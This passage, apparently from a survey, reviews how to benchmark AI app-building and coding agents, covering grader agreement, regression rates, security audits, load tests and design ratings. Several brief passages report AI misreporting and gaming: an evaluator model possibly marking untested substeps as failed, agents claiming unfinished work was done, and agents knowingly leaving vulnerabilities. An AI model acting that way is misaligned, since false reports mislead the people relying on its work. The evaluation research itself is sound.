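Benchmark developers usually validate a browser evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of human testers. For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues chose six tasks and took one application per task from each of three models, for a total of 18 applications and 1,401 substeps. Two reviewers from a pool of three tested each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it or what the other reviewer had decided. Four models also graded every application, and the researchers calculated how often each pair of graders agreed on a substep.

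The human reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of substeps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest mean agreement with them, at 86.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.7%. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%. It also cost about a sixteenth as much per workflow as Claude Sonnet 4.6, possibly because it stopped early and marked the remaining substeps as failed. Yet GPT-5.2 tied for third among the sixteen models at building applications, so a model that builds applications well may still grade them poorly.

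Small differences in agreement on substeps can become large differences in agreement on whole workflows. If an evaluator agrees with people on 86.4% of substeps and its errors are independent, it will agree on every substep in only 23% of ten-substep workflows (0.864¹⁰). The real share is probably higher because errors cluster. For example, an evaluator that can't log in will get most of the following substeps wrong.

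Zhong and colleagues report much higher agreement for ViBench, at 99% over 1,082 steps. Their evaluator may be more reliable because it controls the browser by writing short pieces of code and adapts to each application during testing. But 99% is also higher than the agreement between any two people in the Vibe Code Bench study, so the figures are hard to compare. ViBench's steps may leave less room for interpretation, or the human experts may have worked differently.

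The procedure for checking an evaluator's verdicts can raise agreement considerably. For FullStack-Bench, four student volunteers judged whether the evaluator's recorded session and the database logs supported its verdict. They reviewed 200 results of each type and accepted 90.5% of the front-end verdicts, 94.0% of the back-end and 97.5% of the database. This takes less work than testing each application again, but people may be inclined to accept a verdict they have already seen. A recording also can't show them a working button that the evaluator never found.

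High agreement can also be misleading when most substeps pass. Suppose people test 1,000 substeps and find that 900 work and 100 are broken. Two evaluators then grade the same substeps, with these invented results:

| | Lenient evaluator | Strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Working substeps it passes | 900 | 820 |
| Working substeps it fails (false failures) | 0 | 80 |
| Broken substeps it fails | 0 | 80 |
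| Broken substeps it passes (false passes) | 100 | 20 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 90% |

The lenient evaluator passes everything and is useless, while the strict one catches 80% of the faults. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, separates them:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. For the lenient evaluator it is 90%, so κ = 0. The strict evaluator passes 84% of substeps, so its expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2%, and κ is about 0.56.

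Publishing the rates of false passes and false failures separately is even more useful. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports a small test of this kind with ten working and ten deliberately broken applications. The testing agent made no false passes in 20 checks of the broken applications, but five false failures in 20 checks of the working ones. The sample is too small to rule out false passes, because an agent that missed 14% of faults would still make no false passes in 20 such checks about one time in twenty.

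The researchers call false failures "conservative but safe", because in their system a false failure only triggers an unnecessary repair. In a benchmark, the same error takes points from an application that works. If p is the share of checks an artifact should pass, f the false-failure rate among working functions and g the false-pass rate among broken ones, then

measured score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

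Suppose a checker wrongly fails 5% of working functions and wrongly passes 5% of broken ones. An application that deserves 95% then scores 90.5%, and one that deserves 20% scores 23%, so strong and weak systems look more alike than they are. As models improve, false failures make up more of the errors because more functions work.

Agreement figures should also be reported alongside a human baseline. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines judge models in software engineering studies, which often compare a model with one combined verdict from several people. It instead compares the model with one person whose ratings were left out of the combined verdict, separately for items on which people largely agreed and items they disputed. On three benchmarks of tasks such as summarizing code, the best judge models scored below this human baseline overall. Tran and colleagues avoid the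 problem of combined verdicts by comparing graders in pairs. They could also report the evaluator's accuracy separately for the substeps on which both reviewers agreed, where its errors would be hardest to excuse.

### The second judge

On 23 November 2026, Vals AI added a second judge to Vibe Code Bench. The judge checks the failures that the browser evaluator reports against the recorded evidence. It can overturn a failure if, for example, the evaluator clicked the wrong date and then reported that the slot was missing.

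The second judge reviews only failures and can change them to passes, so it can raise the browser evaluator's score but never lower it.

To see the effect, take the strict evaluator from the invented example. It reported 160 failures, half of them false. Suppose the second judge overturns 70 of the 80 false failures but also, by mistake, 10 of the 80 real ones:

| | Before review | After review |
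|---|---|---|
| False failures | 80 | 10 |
| False passes | 20 | 30 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 96% |
| Measured pass rate (true rate 90%) | 84% | 92% |

The grading is more accurate overall, but the score has gone from too low to too high. The original 20 false passes remain because nobody reviewed them. They could include an application that displays a confirmation but stores nothing. The second judge, or preferably a person, could also review a random sample of passes to estimate how common false passes are.

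Vals AI's published scores can't show how much the second judge contributed, because the same release also introduced a new browser evaluator, repaired some of the checks and required every substep to succeed. Scores fell overall because of that stricter requirement. The earlier figure of 86.4% agreement with people is for the old evaluator alone, so the new combination needs its own study. In November 2025, testing one application cost $10 to $20, often more than building it. The new grading costs about $2, so it is more affordable to check a sample of the passes as well.

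## Scoring modifications and counting what they break

A modification task needs two scores, one for the requested change and one for whatever worked before. A month after opening for bookings, the invented clinic asks for a waiting list. Patients can join a queue when a doctor is fully booked, and the first in the queue gets the slot if somebody cancels. One agent could add this feature correctly but accidentally stop the reminder emails, while another could leave the reminders intact only because it added nothing.

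Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProductWebBench*, measured both in 320 tasks that ask an agent to change an existing website. Over 6,979 runs by thirteen models, the results were:

| | Rest of the site passes | Rest of the site fails |
|---|---|---|
| Requested work complete | 484 | 190 |
| Requested work incomplete | 1,154 | 5,151 |

Agents completed the requested work in 674 runs, but 190 of these (28.2%) failed at least one check on the rest of the site, with problems such as a blank page or content too wide for the screen. Scoring only the requested work would give those 190 runs full marks, while a score based only on the rest of the site would reward the 1,154 runs in which the agent didn't finish the job.

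*SWE-Milestone* (2026) points out that a single pass rate over all the checks can't distinguish an agent that adds features while breaking others from one that breaks nothing and makes no progress. Agents can also get better at adding features while getting worse at preserving existing ones. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, reports that the pass rate rose from Codex 5.3 to Codex 5.4, but so did the share of changes that broke at least one existing test, from 28.1% to 36.7%. That share fell to 23.6% with Codex 5.5.

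### Running the checks before and after

The clinic can measure both scores as follows:

1. Save a copy of the application and its data, run every existing check and record which ones pass.
2. Write checks for the new request and run them on the old version too. They should fail, because a check that already passes can't show that the agent did anything.
3. Retire the old checks that the request makes obsolete.
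4. Give the agent the request and let it change the application.
5. Run the remaining old checks and the new ones on the changed application, starting from the saved data.

As an invented example, suppose the clinic now has 45 checks, and platform A's version passes 42 of them. Adding the waiting list makes two of the 42 obsolete. One required a cancelled slot to become available to everyone at once, and the other required a fully booked doctor's page to show only a suggestion to try another doctor. That leaves 40, of which 37 still pass after the change and three fail. The clinic also wrote ten new checks, and eight of them pass.

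The regression rate is

R = (checks passing before and failing after) / (checks passing before)

Here R = 3/40 = 7.5%, and the score for the new feature is 8/10 = 80%. The retired checks count in neither.

The zero-regression rate is the share of modification tasks in which the platform breaks nothing that worked before. It shows how widely the broken checks are spread across tasks. Suppose a platform makes ten changes, each to an application with 40 passing checks, and breaks 30 of the 400 checks in total. R is 7.5% whether one change broke all 30 or every change broke three, but the zero-regression rate is 90% in the first case and 0% in the second.

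Deciding which checks are obsolete is easier when a correct version of the change already exists. *SWE-EVO* (2025) uses changes from the histories of real software projects, and its regression checks are the tests that pass both before and after the reference solution is applied. This automatically excludes any test that the reference solution fails. The clinic has no reference solution, so someone has to decide which checks are obsolete from the request alone, before seeing what either platform built. Someone who had already seen the results might be tempted to excuse a failure by calling the check obsolete.

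Some old checks also need updating even though they still pass. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) distinguishes tests that a change breaks, tests that it makes stale and tests that still need to be written. In one of its tasks, a change of only 12 lines meant updating five tests in three files. Three coding agents repaired all the broken tests. The agent the researchers examined most closely found affected tests by running them and stopped once everything passed, so it could not find stale ones. For the clinic, a stale check might open a fully booked day and verify that it has no free slots. It would still pass, but it should now also look for the button to join the queue.

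### What the regression rate leaves out

R counts every broken check equally, so the clinic's three failures give 7.5% whether they are all lists sorted in the wrong order or one of them lets patients read each other's appointments. In the second case, the clinic has to take the application offline. Benchmark authors can mark the most serious checks in advance and report separately whether any of them broke.

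R also favours platforms whose applications were weak to begin with. Suppose platform B's version passed only 12 of the old checks before the change:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Old checks passing before | 40 | 12 |
| Of these, failing after | 3 | 0 |
| Regression rate | 7.5% | 0% |
| Old checks passing after | 37 | 12 |

B has the better regression rate, but A's version still has about three times as many working functions. The 12 functions that worked on B are probably the simplest ones, which are harder to break. If nothing worked before the change, R is 0/0, which is undefined. Leaving such tasks out of the average, or counting them as 0%, would help whichever platform had the most of them, so a benchmark should report how many there were, along with the counts used to calculate R.

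Scores also depend on the kind of change. WebCompass, by Lei and colleagues, has 600 editing tasks and 600 repair tasks, and a judge model scored each result on several scales. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.5 out of 100 for keeping the page's interactions working during repairs, but only 65.8 on the nearest equivalent for edits. The gap doesn't show that the model was more careful when repairing, because repairs rarely involved interactive elements. Nine of the eleven kinds of planted defect concerned appearance or page structure. The editing score also covers whether the new component works, which a modification benchmark should score separately from whether existing interactions still work. Finding the cause of the defect was the hard part of repair, and the same model scored 48.5 on it.

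Some benchmarks build regressions into one overall score. SWE-EVO gives partial credit for progress but sets a task's score to zero if any earlier test breaks, so platform A would get nothing for its waiting list. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty instead:

score = 0.5s + 0.3g + 0.2v − 0.05b

Here s is the share of stages completed, g is the share of checks passed, v is 1 if every final check passes and 0 otherwise, and b is the number of breaks. A negative result becomes zero. Because b counts a broken check at every checkpoint that records it, one fault recorded at ten checkpoints subtracts 0.5 from the score, as much as completing no stages would. The researchers describe these weights as design choices.

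Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, use the net change in the number of passing tests:

a = (passing after − passing before) / (passing in the target version − passing before)

For the waiting list, 40 checks passed before the change and 45 pass after it (37 old and eight new). The target is 50, so a = 5/10 = 0.5. An agent that got five new checks to pass and broke nothing would also score 0.5. If fewer checks pass than at the start, the researchers divide by the starting number instead, so −1 means the agent broke everything. This net score is useful for tracking progress over many changes, but it should be reported with R.

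### Separating breakage from grading errors

A browser evaluator may fail a check that it passed an hour earlier on the same application. To estimate how often this happens, the clinic can run the old checks twice before the change. If one of the 40 that passed the first time fails the second time, about 2.5 percentage points of the measured 7.5% are grading noise. The clinic can then estimate that the change broke about two checks, although one extra run measures the noise only roughly.

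The zero-regression rate is far more sensitive to this. If each of 40 working checks has an independent 2.5% chance of failing by mistake, all 40 will pass only 36% of the time (0.975⁴⁰), so the benchmark would report a regression in 64% of changes that broke nothing. To reduce these false reports, the clinic could accept a check into the baseline only if it passes three times in a row, and repeat any check that fails afterwards. If runs keep disagreeing, however, the application may be at fault, since some real faults are intermittent.

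Wu and colleagues reduced the noise by using fixed, scripted checks. They ran the same checks on the untouched website and again after each stage of the work, so they could tell a new fault from one that was there all along. For 586 of the runs that completed the requested work, they had both sets of results:

| What the agent broke | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something that worked on the original site | 66 | 11.3% |
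| Something that had worked earlier in the same run | 57 | 9.7% |
| Either of these | 107 | 18.3% |

Sixteen runs are in both of the first two rows. Of the 107 runs, 78 still failed a check on the rest of the site at the end. The other 29 had recovered, so a benchmark that tested only the final version would have missed their earlier failures. That omission is harmless for a customer who sees only the final version, but it matters more to the clinic, whose patients use the application between changes.

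### Whose application the agent changes

ViBench has agents extend both a shared reference application and their own earlier output. The shared application gives every agent the same baseline for R, which removes the advantage of starting from a weak application.

Zhong and colleagues tested nine models, five closed and four open-weight, across 105 artifacts. Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of the artifacts fully correct on the first try and GPT-5.2 got 42%, while no open-weight model exceeded 12%. Georgian gives the top two scores as 45.7% and 41.9%, which match 48 and 44 successes out of 105, so each model seems to have produced 105 artifacts, and the two leaders were apparently only four artifacts apart.

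Georgian describes extension as inherently harder than creation, because the agent first has to understand existing code. Yet extending the stable reference application proved easier, probably because it already had working versions of things agents often get wrong, such as login and data storage. Seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own code without that help, and the share of complete failures rose sharply.

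These models date from early 2026, and the comparison may look different now. ViBench's newer results, from May 2026, cover only creation, as does Vals AI's December 2026 leaderboard. Vals AI also mentions Vibe Code Bench 1-100, which, judging by its name, seems to test work on an application after the first version. The company says a pass on that benchmark requires every substep to succeed, but its Vibe Code Bench results include no scores for 1-100.

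EvoWeb, from October 2026, is a newer study of agents extending their own work. Nukrai and colleagues gave 14 models ten successive requests for each of 32 applications. After each follow-up request, a browser evaluator ran five tests. Three covered the new feature, one combined it with an earlier feature, and one repeated a test from an earlier request. Models scored lowest on the tests that combined features. In the clinic's case, patients might be able to join the waiting list, but nothing would happen when a receptionist cancelled an appointment in the older calendar.

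EvoWeb's repeated tests don't give a regression rate, because there is only one per request and a failure may mean that the function never worked. Calculating R would require repeating every test that had passed.

The clinic should test platforms A and B on their own earlier output. A company choosing a model to work on its existing software would learn more by starting every model from the same application, preferably one similar to that software.

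### Longer sequences of changes

A benchmark with many successive changes needs a rule for what happens after a failure. Web-Bench, from 2025, ends a project after a failed retry. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 25.1% of tasks before its first failure, or about five of the 20 in each project, in the best of five attempts. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the stopping rule is still instructive because it penalizes early failures so heavily. An agent that fails at task 6 gets no credit for anything it could have done in tasks 7 to 20.

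Nukrai and colleagues let every agent continue to the end and then calculate what users with different levels of patience would have received. Suppose an agent scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 on three requests. Users whose minimum standard is 0.6 or lower stay for all three and receive (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.83. More demanding users give up after the second request and receive (1.0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.53. If users' minimum standards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.71. The researchers call this average the Grade. Fable 5 had the highest at 0.694, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.684. The method avoids choosing one arbitrary stopping point, although real users' standards are unlikely to be spread evenly.

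SWE-CI has longer sequences, though its tasks come from Python projects rather than web applications. Each of its 100 tasks begins with an old version of a real project, which the agents must update to pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days newer. One agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A second agent, normally using the same model, implements them without running the tests. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

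Chen and colleagues counted a task towards the zero-regression rate only if no passing test broke in any round. Most of the 20 models had a rate below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 0.5. Even an agent that rarely breaks anything can have a low rate, because a long task gives it many chances to do so. An agent with a 7% chance of causing a regression in each round would get through 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time (0.93²⁰). The rates for single changes and for whole sequences therefore need separate labels.

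The main SWE-CI score gives later rounds more weight:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the net change after round i, as defined earlier, and γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent's values over three rounds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another's are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With γ = 1, both score 0.40. With γ = 2, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.31. The rationale for giving later rounds more weight is that well-organized code should remain easy to change, so an agent that wrote such code early on will do better later. As Chen and colleagues increased γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Publishing the unweighted average as well would let readers see how much the weighting affects the scores.

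*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs from scratch and then extend them. It contains 36 problems with 196 stages, and the specifications describe only what each program should do, leaving its internal design to the agent. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python code, then adds support for two more programming languages in the next stage. An agent that assumed the tool would only ever handle Python has a lot to rewrite. Agents continue from their own code at each stage, so they face the consequences of their earlier design choices. Some other benchmarks remove those consequences by replacing the agent's code with a reference solution between stages.

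All the tests from earlier stages still apply at later ones. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing all the new tests in 28.1% of stages but all the new and old tests in only 14.8%. So in nearly half of the stages where it passed every new test, it failed at least one older test. Not all of these failures are regressions, because a function that never worked also fails at every later stage. Separating the two would require the before-and-after comparison used for R.

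### How errors accumulate

Suppose each change to the clinic's application breaks 7.5% of the original checks that still pass, and nobody repairs anything. After five changes, about 68% of the original behaviour still works (0.925⁵). If 2.5 of those 7.5 percentage points are grading errors, about 77% still works (0.95⁵), because a grading error doesn't damage the application and so doesn't carry over to the next change.

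The assumption that nobody repairs anything may be nearly true when an agent works alone. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 tasks, each developing a feature over two to ten stages. In the stages after a failure, the agents failed to notice the earlier error about 95% of the time, and the tests they wrote rarely covered earlier stages.

Agents also tend to break their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents chains of requests, regressions were the most common first failure for every model, at 37% to 55% of the total. The researchers identified 1,251 places where a change broke a test that should have kept passing. In 1,111 of them, the test covered work the agent had done for an earlier request in the same chain. The agent no longer had the earlier conversation and had never seen the tests. A judge model flagged about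 a quarter or more of the study's failures as possibly the fault of the tests, so the exact shares are uncertain.

People who can't read code may not notice these losses either. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) built four small applications with each of Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. Every application went through the same four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganization and a change to a feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected beforehand, checked each version by hand and found 23 distinct failures. Some were present from the start, so the total can't be converted into a regression rate, but in several cases a later request clearly undid an earlier one.

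One application scheduled workshop speakers and allowed each speaker only one slot. A later request let several speakers share a slot, and all three systems dropped the original rule, although the new request didn't contradict it. The schedule still looked normal. Similarly, when the systems turned a task board into a whiteboard, the cards stopped showing their status in all three versions. If the clinic asked for group appointments, it could lose its protection against double bookings in the same way, and testing only the new feature wouldn't reveal the loss.

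The code may also become harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues measured the share of a program's complexity that was in functions with more than ten independent paths, weighting each function by its number of paths times the square root of its length. This share rose in 77% of the agents' sequences, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 public Python projects. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered the starting share but generally didn't stop it from rising. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 passed every test in 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8% without them.

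Accumulating faults are much less of a problem when somebody tests each version and reports them. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), developers built web applications using code editors with built-in agents and requested corrections until the result passed validation. They always succeeded, averaging 0.33 to 3.33 rounds of correction per project. Faults with no visible sign, such as an unresponsive button, took more effort because the developer had to find out what had gone wrong before describing it to the agent.

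The clinic should therefore run the full set of checks after every change and send any regressions back to the platform before making the next request. If it skips the repairs, the baseline for its next change will be the 45 passing checks, 37 old and eight new. The three broken checks will no longer count towards R, so the clinic should keep them on a separate list of known faults.

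## Scoring security, code quality, design and readiness for use

An application can pass every workflow and still be unfit for use. Workflows usually test one person at a time using the application as intended. They don't show whether a patient could read someone else's records by editing a web address, whether a programmer could safely change the code, or how much work remains before the clinic can start taking bookings.

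In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured a similar gap in bug fixing. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. When they rejected a fix, they gave the main reason: it didn't work, it broke other code, or the code was poor.

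Maintainers also turn down work by people, so METR had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance scores still averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

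The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback, so the gap may be smaller now. A clinic also has no maintainers to satisfy, and might not care about untidy code until it needs a change. But some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests missed this.

### Two frameworks with many metrics

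*SWE-WebDevBench*, released in May 2026, evaluates app-building platforms as if a customer had hired them as software agencies. Its 68 metrics fall into seven groups. The 25 primary metrics count towards the published score, and the 43 diagnostic metrics help explain it. The framework covers both creation and modification from three viewpoints: product management, engineering and operations. It has two levels of complexity, one for business applications with several user roles, like the clinic's, and one for applications built around AI.

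In a small sample of six platforms, none scored above 60% on engineering quality or 65% on security. The lowest score for handling simultaneous use was 6%. Saxena and colleagues also found that platforms oversimplified detailed business requirements when turning them into technical plans, and that the amount of human work left at the end varied substantially.

WebCoderBench covers less, because it grades only front ends written in plain HTML, but Liu and colleagues explain how they calculate each of its 24 metrics. Every metric gives a score from 0 to 100, and the metrics fall into nine perspectives:

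| Perspective | Scored by fixed rules | Scored by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | Recommended web practices, error handling, errors while running, syntax | General correctness |
| Visual quality | Consistency of components, icons and layout; empty space; colour harmony | Overall impression |
| Content quality | Writing, images and video, placeholder images, missing files | |
| Performance | Loading speed | |
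| Accessibility | Use by disabled people, browser compatibility, mobile layout | |
| Maintainability | Unused code, comments | |
| Functional alignment | | Requested functions |
| Visual alignment | | Requested appearance |
| Content alignment | | Requested content |

The list has no separate security metric, and some of its metrics apply to few applications. For example, most applications contained no images or video, so Liu and colleagues could score their quality for only 20 to 147 of the 1,572 applications from each of the twelve models. They exclude unscored applications from the average, so an agent can avoid a low score on this metric by using no images or video.

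### Understanding the request

A benchmark can measure how well an agent understood a request with a checklist of what the customer asked for. In WebCoderBench, a judge model reads the code and calculates the share of checklist items the code contains. Because the judge only reads the code, it may give credit for functions that don't work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents. Common failures included code that looked complete but had no working implementation, and unsupported claims that the work was finished.

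Requiring each item to work in the running application prevents this, but then the score is almost the same as the workflow score. To measure understanding separately, a benchmark can grade the plan that a platform writes before it starts coding. The clinic request describes receptionists and doctors with different access. If platform B's plan has only one kind of staff account, B misunderstood the request. If the plan has both kinds but the receptionists' calendar won't open in the finished application, B understood the request and made a mistake later.

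A platform could get a high score for its plan by just rewording the request. The grader should therefore look for decisions the request makes necessary, such as what happens to a patient's deposit when a receptionist cancels the appointment. If the request doesn't settle this, asking the clinic is also a good answer.

### Security

Security checks test whether an application blocks actions that a user isn't allowed to take. For the clinic, a script could sign in as a patient, open one of that patient's appointments and record the request the browser sends to the server. It would then change the appointment number to another patient's and resend the request, which the server should reject. A browser evaluator would probably miss a failure here, because no button on the page sends the altered request. The script must also confirm that patients can open their own appointments, or an application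 with no working appointments would pass.

Faults like this are very common. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, researchers randomly chose 200 of the 984 live web applications they had found, all of which had public code and signs of having been built with Claude Code or Lovable. Their audit had four steps:

1. Two AI agents audited each application, each using two different sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports in total.
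2. The researchers merged duplicates and removed faults that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities.
3. Another agent tried to show that each one was exploitable, using harmless probes of the live site, and kept 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and confirmed 1,186.

The audit found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%). The researchers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. The most common type was broken access control, which includes the appointment fault above and affected 64% of the applications. The audit seems to have missed little, since it found 95.7% of the known faults in an application designed for security training. The study has no matching group of applications written by people, so it can't show whether AI-built ones are less secure.

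The audit also shows why a benchmark shouldn't count unconfirmed warnings. The last two steps eliminated about 44% of the 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities.

Even confirmed vulnerabilities are hard to turn into a fair score. Applications with at most 5,000 lines of code had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities, and those with more than 20,000 lines had 12.4. But the small applications had more per thousand lines, 0.85 compared with 0.22 in the large ones. A simple count therefore favours platforms that build less, while a count per thousand lines favours those that write unnecessary code. Using the same fixed list of security checks for every platform avoids both problems.

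Those checks have to cover more than the requirements stated in the request. In 55.5% of cases, the vulnerability broke an unstated security rule, such as the need to check permissions on the server. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that wrote insecure code were less likely to plan, code and test for unstated security requirements. Every check must still follow from the specification, but one plain sentence, such as "Patients can see only their own appointments", is enough to justify many checks without telling the agent how to pass them.

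The wording of a request can also change the security score. The researchers recreated the state of the code before 70 of the vulnerabilities appeared and gave an agent the same task again, three times under each of eight conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6-Terra (baseline) | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
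| Harness adds security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, while switching from the mid-range model to the strongest made almost no difference. Detailed technical instructions made security worse. The researchers concluded from the agents' working records that agents given such instructions followed them more literally and used less of their own judgment. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability returned, the agent had recognized the risk but left the code insecure.

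The clinic should therefore send A and B exactly the same words. If platform A adds its own hidden security instructions to every request, the comparison is still fair, because A's customers will get the same benefit.

The clinic also needs to repeat its security checks after every modification. In 110 cases, an agent applied a protection in one part of an application but not in others that needed it. In one application, a new access check covered the newest functions but not 11 older ones.

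### Simultaneous users

The server checks that a slot is free and then saves the booking. If two patients press "Book" for the same slot at once, the server may make both checks before it saves either booking, and then both patients get the slot. The usual fix is a database rule that rejects a second booking for the same doctor and time.

A script can test this by sending both requests together and then checking that the database contains exactly one booking. The fault depends on timing, so one attempt isn't enough. If the requests collide in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will miss the fault 90% of the time, but 30 independent attempts will all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

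An application could also avoid double bookings by processing all of the clinic's booking requests one at a time. It would pass this test but might be too slow to use on a busy morning, so the clinic needs to measure speed under load as well.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) describes a load test for servers that run AI models, and much of the procedure would also suit a web application. The test covers eight load levels, from 5 to 1,000 simulated users, and repeats each level five times. Every run begins with a 30-second warm-up that is excluded from the results.

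This procedure would mislead the clinic because each simulated user waits for a reply before sending another request, so the test sends fewer requests as the server slows down. With 50 simulated users and replies that take one second, the server receives about 50 requests a second. If replies slow to five seconds, it receives only about 10. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026) warns that tests with a fixed number of users can hide the delays that real traffic would cause. When the clinic releases new slots at eight in the morning, patients will keep arriving however slow the server is. A better test sends requests at a fixed rate, based on the busiest hour the clinic expects.

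### Maintainability

Maintainability is how easily somebody can change the code later. One of WebCoderBench's two metrics for it is the share of lines that are comments, the notes that programmers leave in code to explain it:

score = min(10√c + 60, 100)

Here c is the percentage of lines that are comments. Code without comments scores 60, and code with at least 16% comment lines scores 100. An agent can score 100 by making every sixth line a comment, even if the comments are useless.

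This metric strongly affected the ranking. GPT-5-Codex-High came ninth of the fourteen systems, largely because its code had few comments. Without the two maintainability metrics, it would have come third.

Making a change is a more direct test of how modifiable code is. An expert interviewed for *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) thought the best measure was the time a change takes and the number of lines it affects. The clinic could have the same programmer or coding agent add the waiting list to both A's and B's applications, then compare the time, the lines changed and the regression rate, since a quick change of a few lines may break something else. If each platform changed its own application, the result would also depend on how good the platform was at making changes.

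A review by experienced programmers, like METR's, can find problems that no formula covers, but it is expensive. It also needs a human baseline, because reviewers accepted only 68% of the work done by humans.

### Visual design

Designers often disagree about how many points a page deserves, so some benchmarks ask people to choose between two pages instead. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) used this method to compare ten tools, including Lovable, Replit and Bolt. Each tool built a site for each of 30 requests. The 194 experts, most of them designers, web developers or researchers, saw two sites for the same request side by side, without knowing which tools had made them. They had to view both pages in full and then choose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client, a question meant to get professional judgments instead of personal taste.

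The experts made 4,075 such choices. TrueSkill, a rating system originally designed for matching players in online games, converted them into a ranking. Every tool started each request with a rating of 25. A win raised its rating and a loss lowered it, and unexpected results changed it more. A tool's final score was its average rating over the 30 requests. Orchids came first with 30.12 and won 67.5% of its comparisons, while Replit came last with 20.95 and won 38.9%. Differences were less clear in the middle of the ranking, and Orchids' 95% interval overlapped those of all but the bottom two tools.

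These ratings are for the tools as they were in August 2025, and they cover appearance only. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out loading time, accessibility and code quality. None of the requests needed a login, although ten of the 30 were for applications that save data. A tool could therefore do well with attractive templates and a weak back end. The comparison included no sites by human designers, so the ratings can't show whether even the best tool matches professional work.

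Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a more open version of this method, in which users make their own requests and vote for one of two anonymous models' results. Because users can judge whether an application does what they wanted as well as how it looks, their votes are a useful measure of overall preference but not a separate design score.

Fixed rules are cheaper than either kind of vote, but they can penalize good design. WebCoderBench, for example, lowers the score as the largest empty rectangle in a screenshot grows. This catches a page whose content failed to appear, but it also penalizes a deliberately spacious layout, and an agent could raise its score by filling the space with decoration.

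### Accessibility and speed

Accessibility is how well people with disabilities can use an application. The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of requirements such as readable contrast and text descriptions of images. Automated tools can test many of these in seconds, but a site can score well and still have many faults. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) tested 90 websites built by coding agents. On average, a site scored 88.33 but had about 80 faults, which broke 3.6 different WCAG requirements.

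The number of faults can also mislead, because one mistake may appear many times. If none of the 80 slot buttons in the clinic's calendar has a label, a blind patient can't book. A tool may count this as 80 faults, although one correction would fix them all.

These scores may also do little to separate good tools from weak ones. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, applications built with GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf had average accessibility scores of 88.4, 87.9 and 87.7. Their back ends differed much more, averaging 3.2, 3.9 and 1.3 reliability problems.

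An automated tool can check that a button has a label but not whether the label makes sense, so an agent could label all 80 buttons "button" and pass. The clinic should add two workflows to the automated score, booking an appointment using only the keyboard and booking one with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Ideally, somebody who uses a screen reader every day would do the second.

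WebCoderBench measures speed with Lighthouse, Google's free tool for testing web pages. Lighthouse records, among other things, how soon the main content appears and how long the page takes to respond to the user. Liu and colleagues run every page from a server on the same machine. This makes the comparison between models fair but leaves out hosting delays, which matter to the clinic because A and B each provide their own hosting. An empty calendar also loads faster than a full one, so both applications should contain the same realistic set of appointments before the test.

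### Deployment and the work that remains

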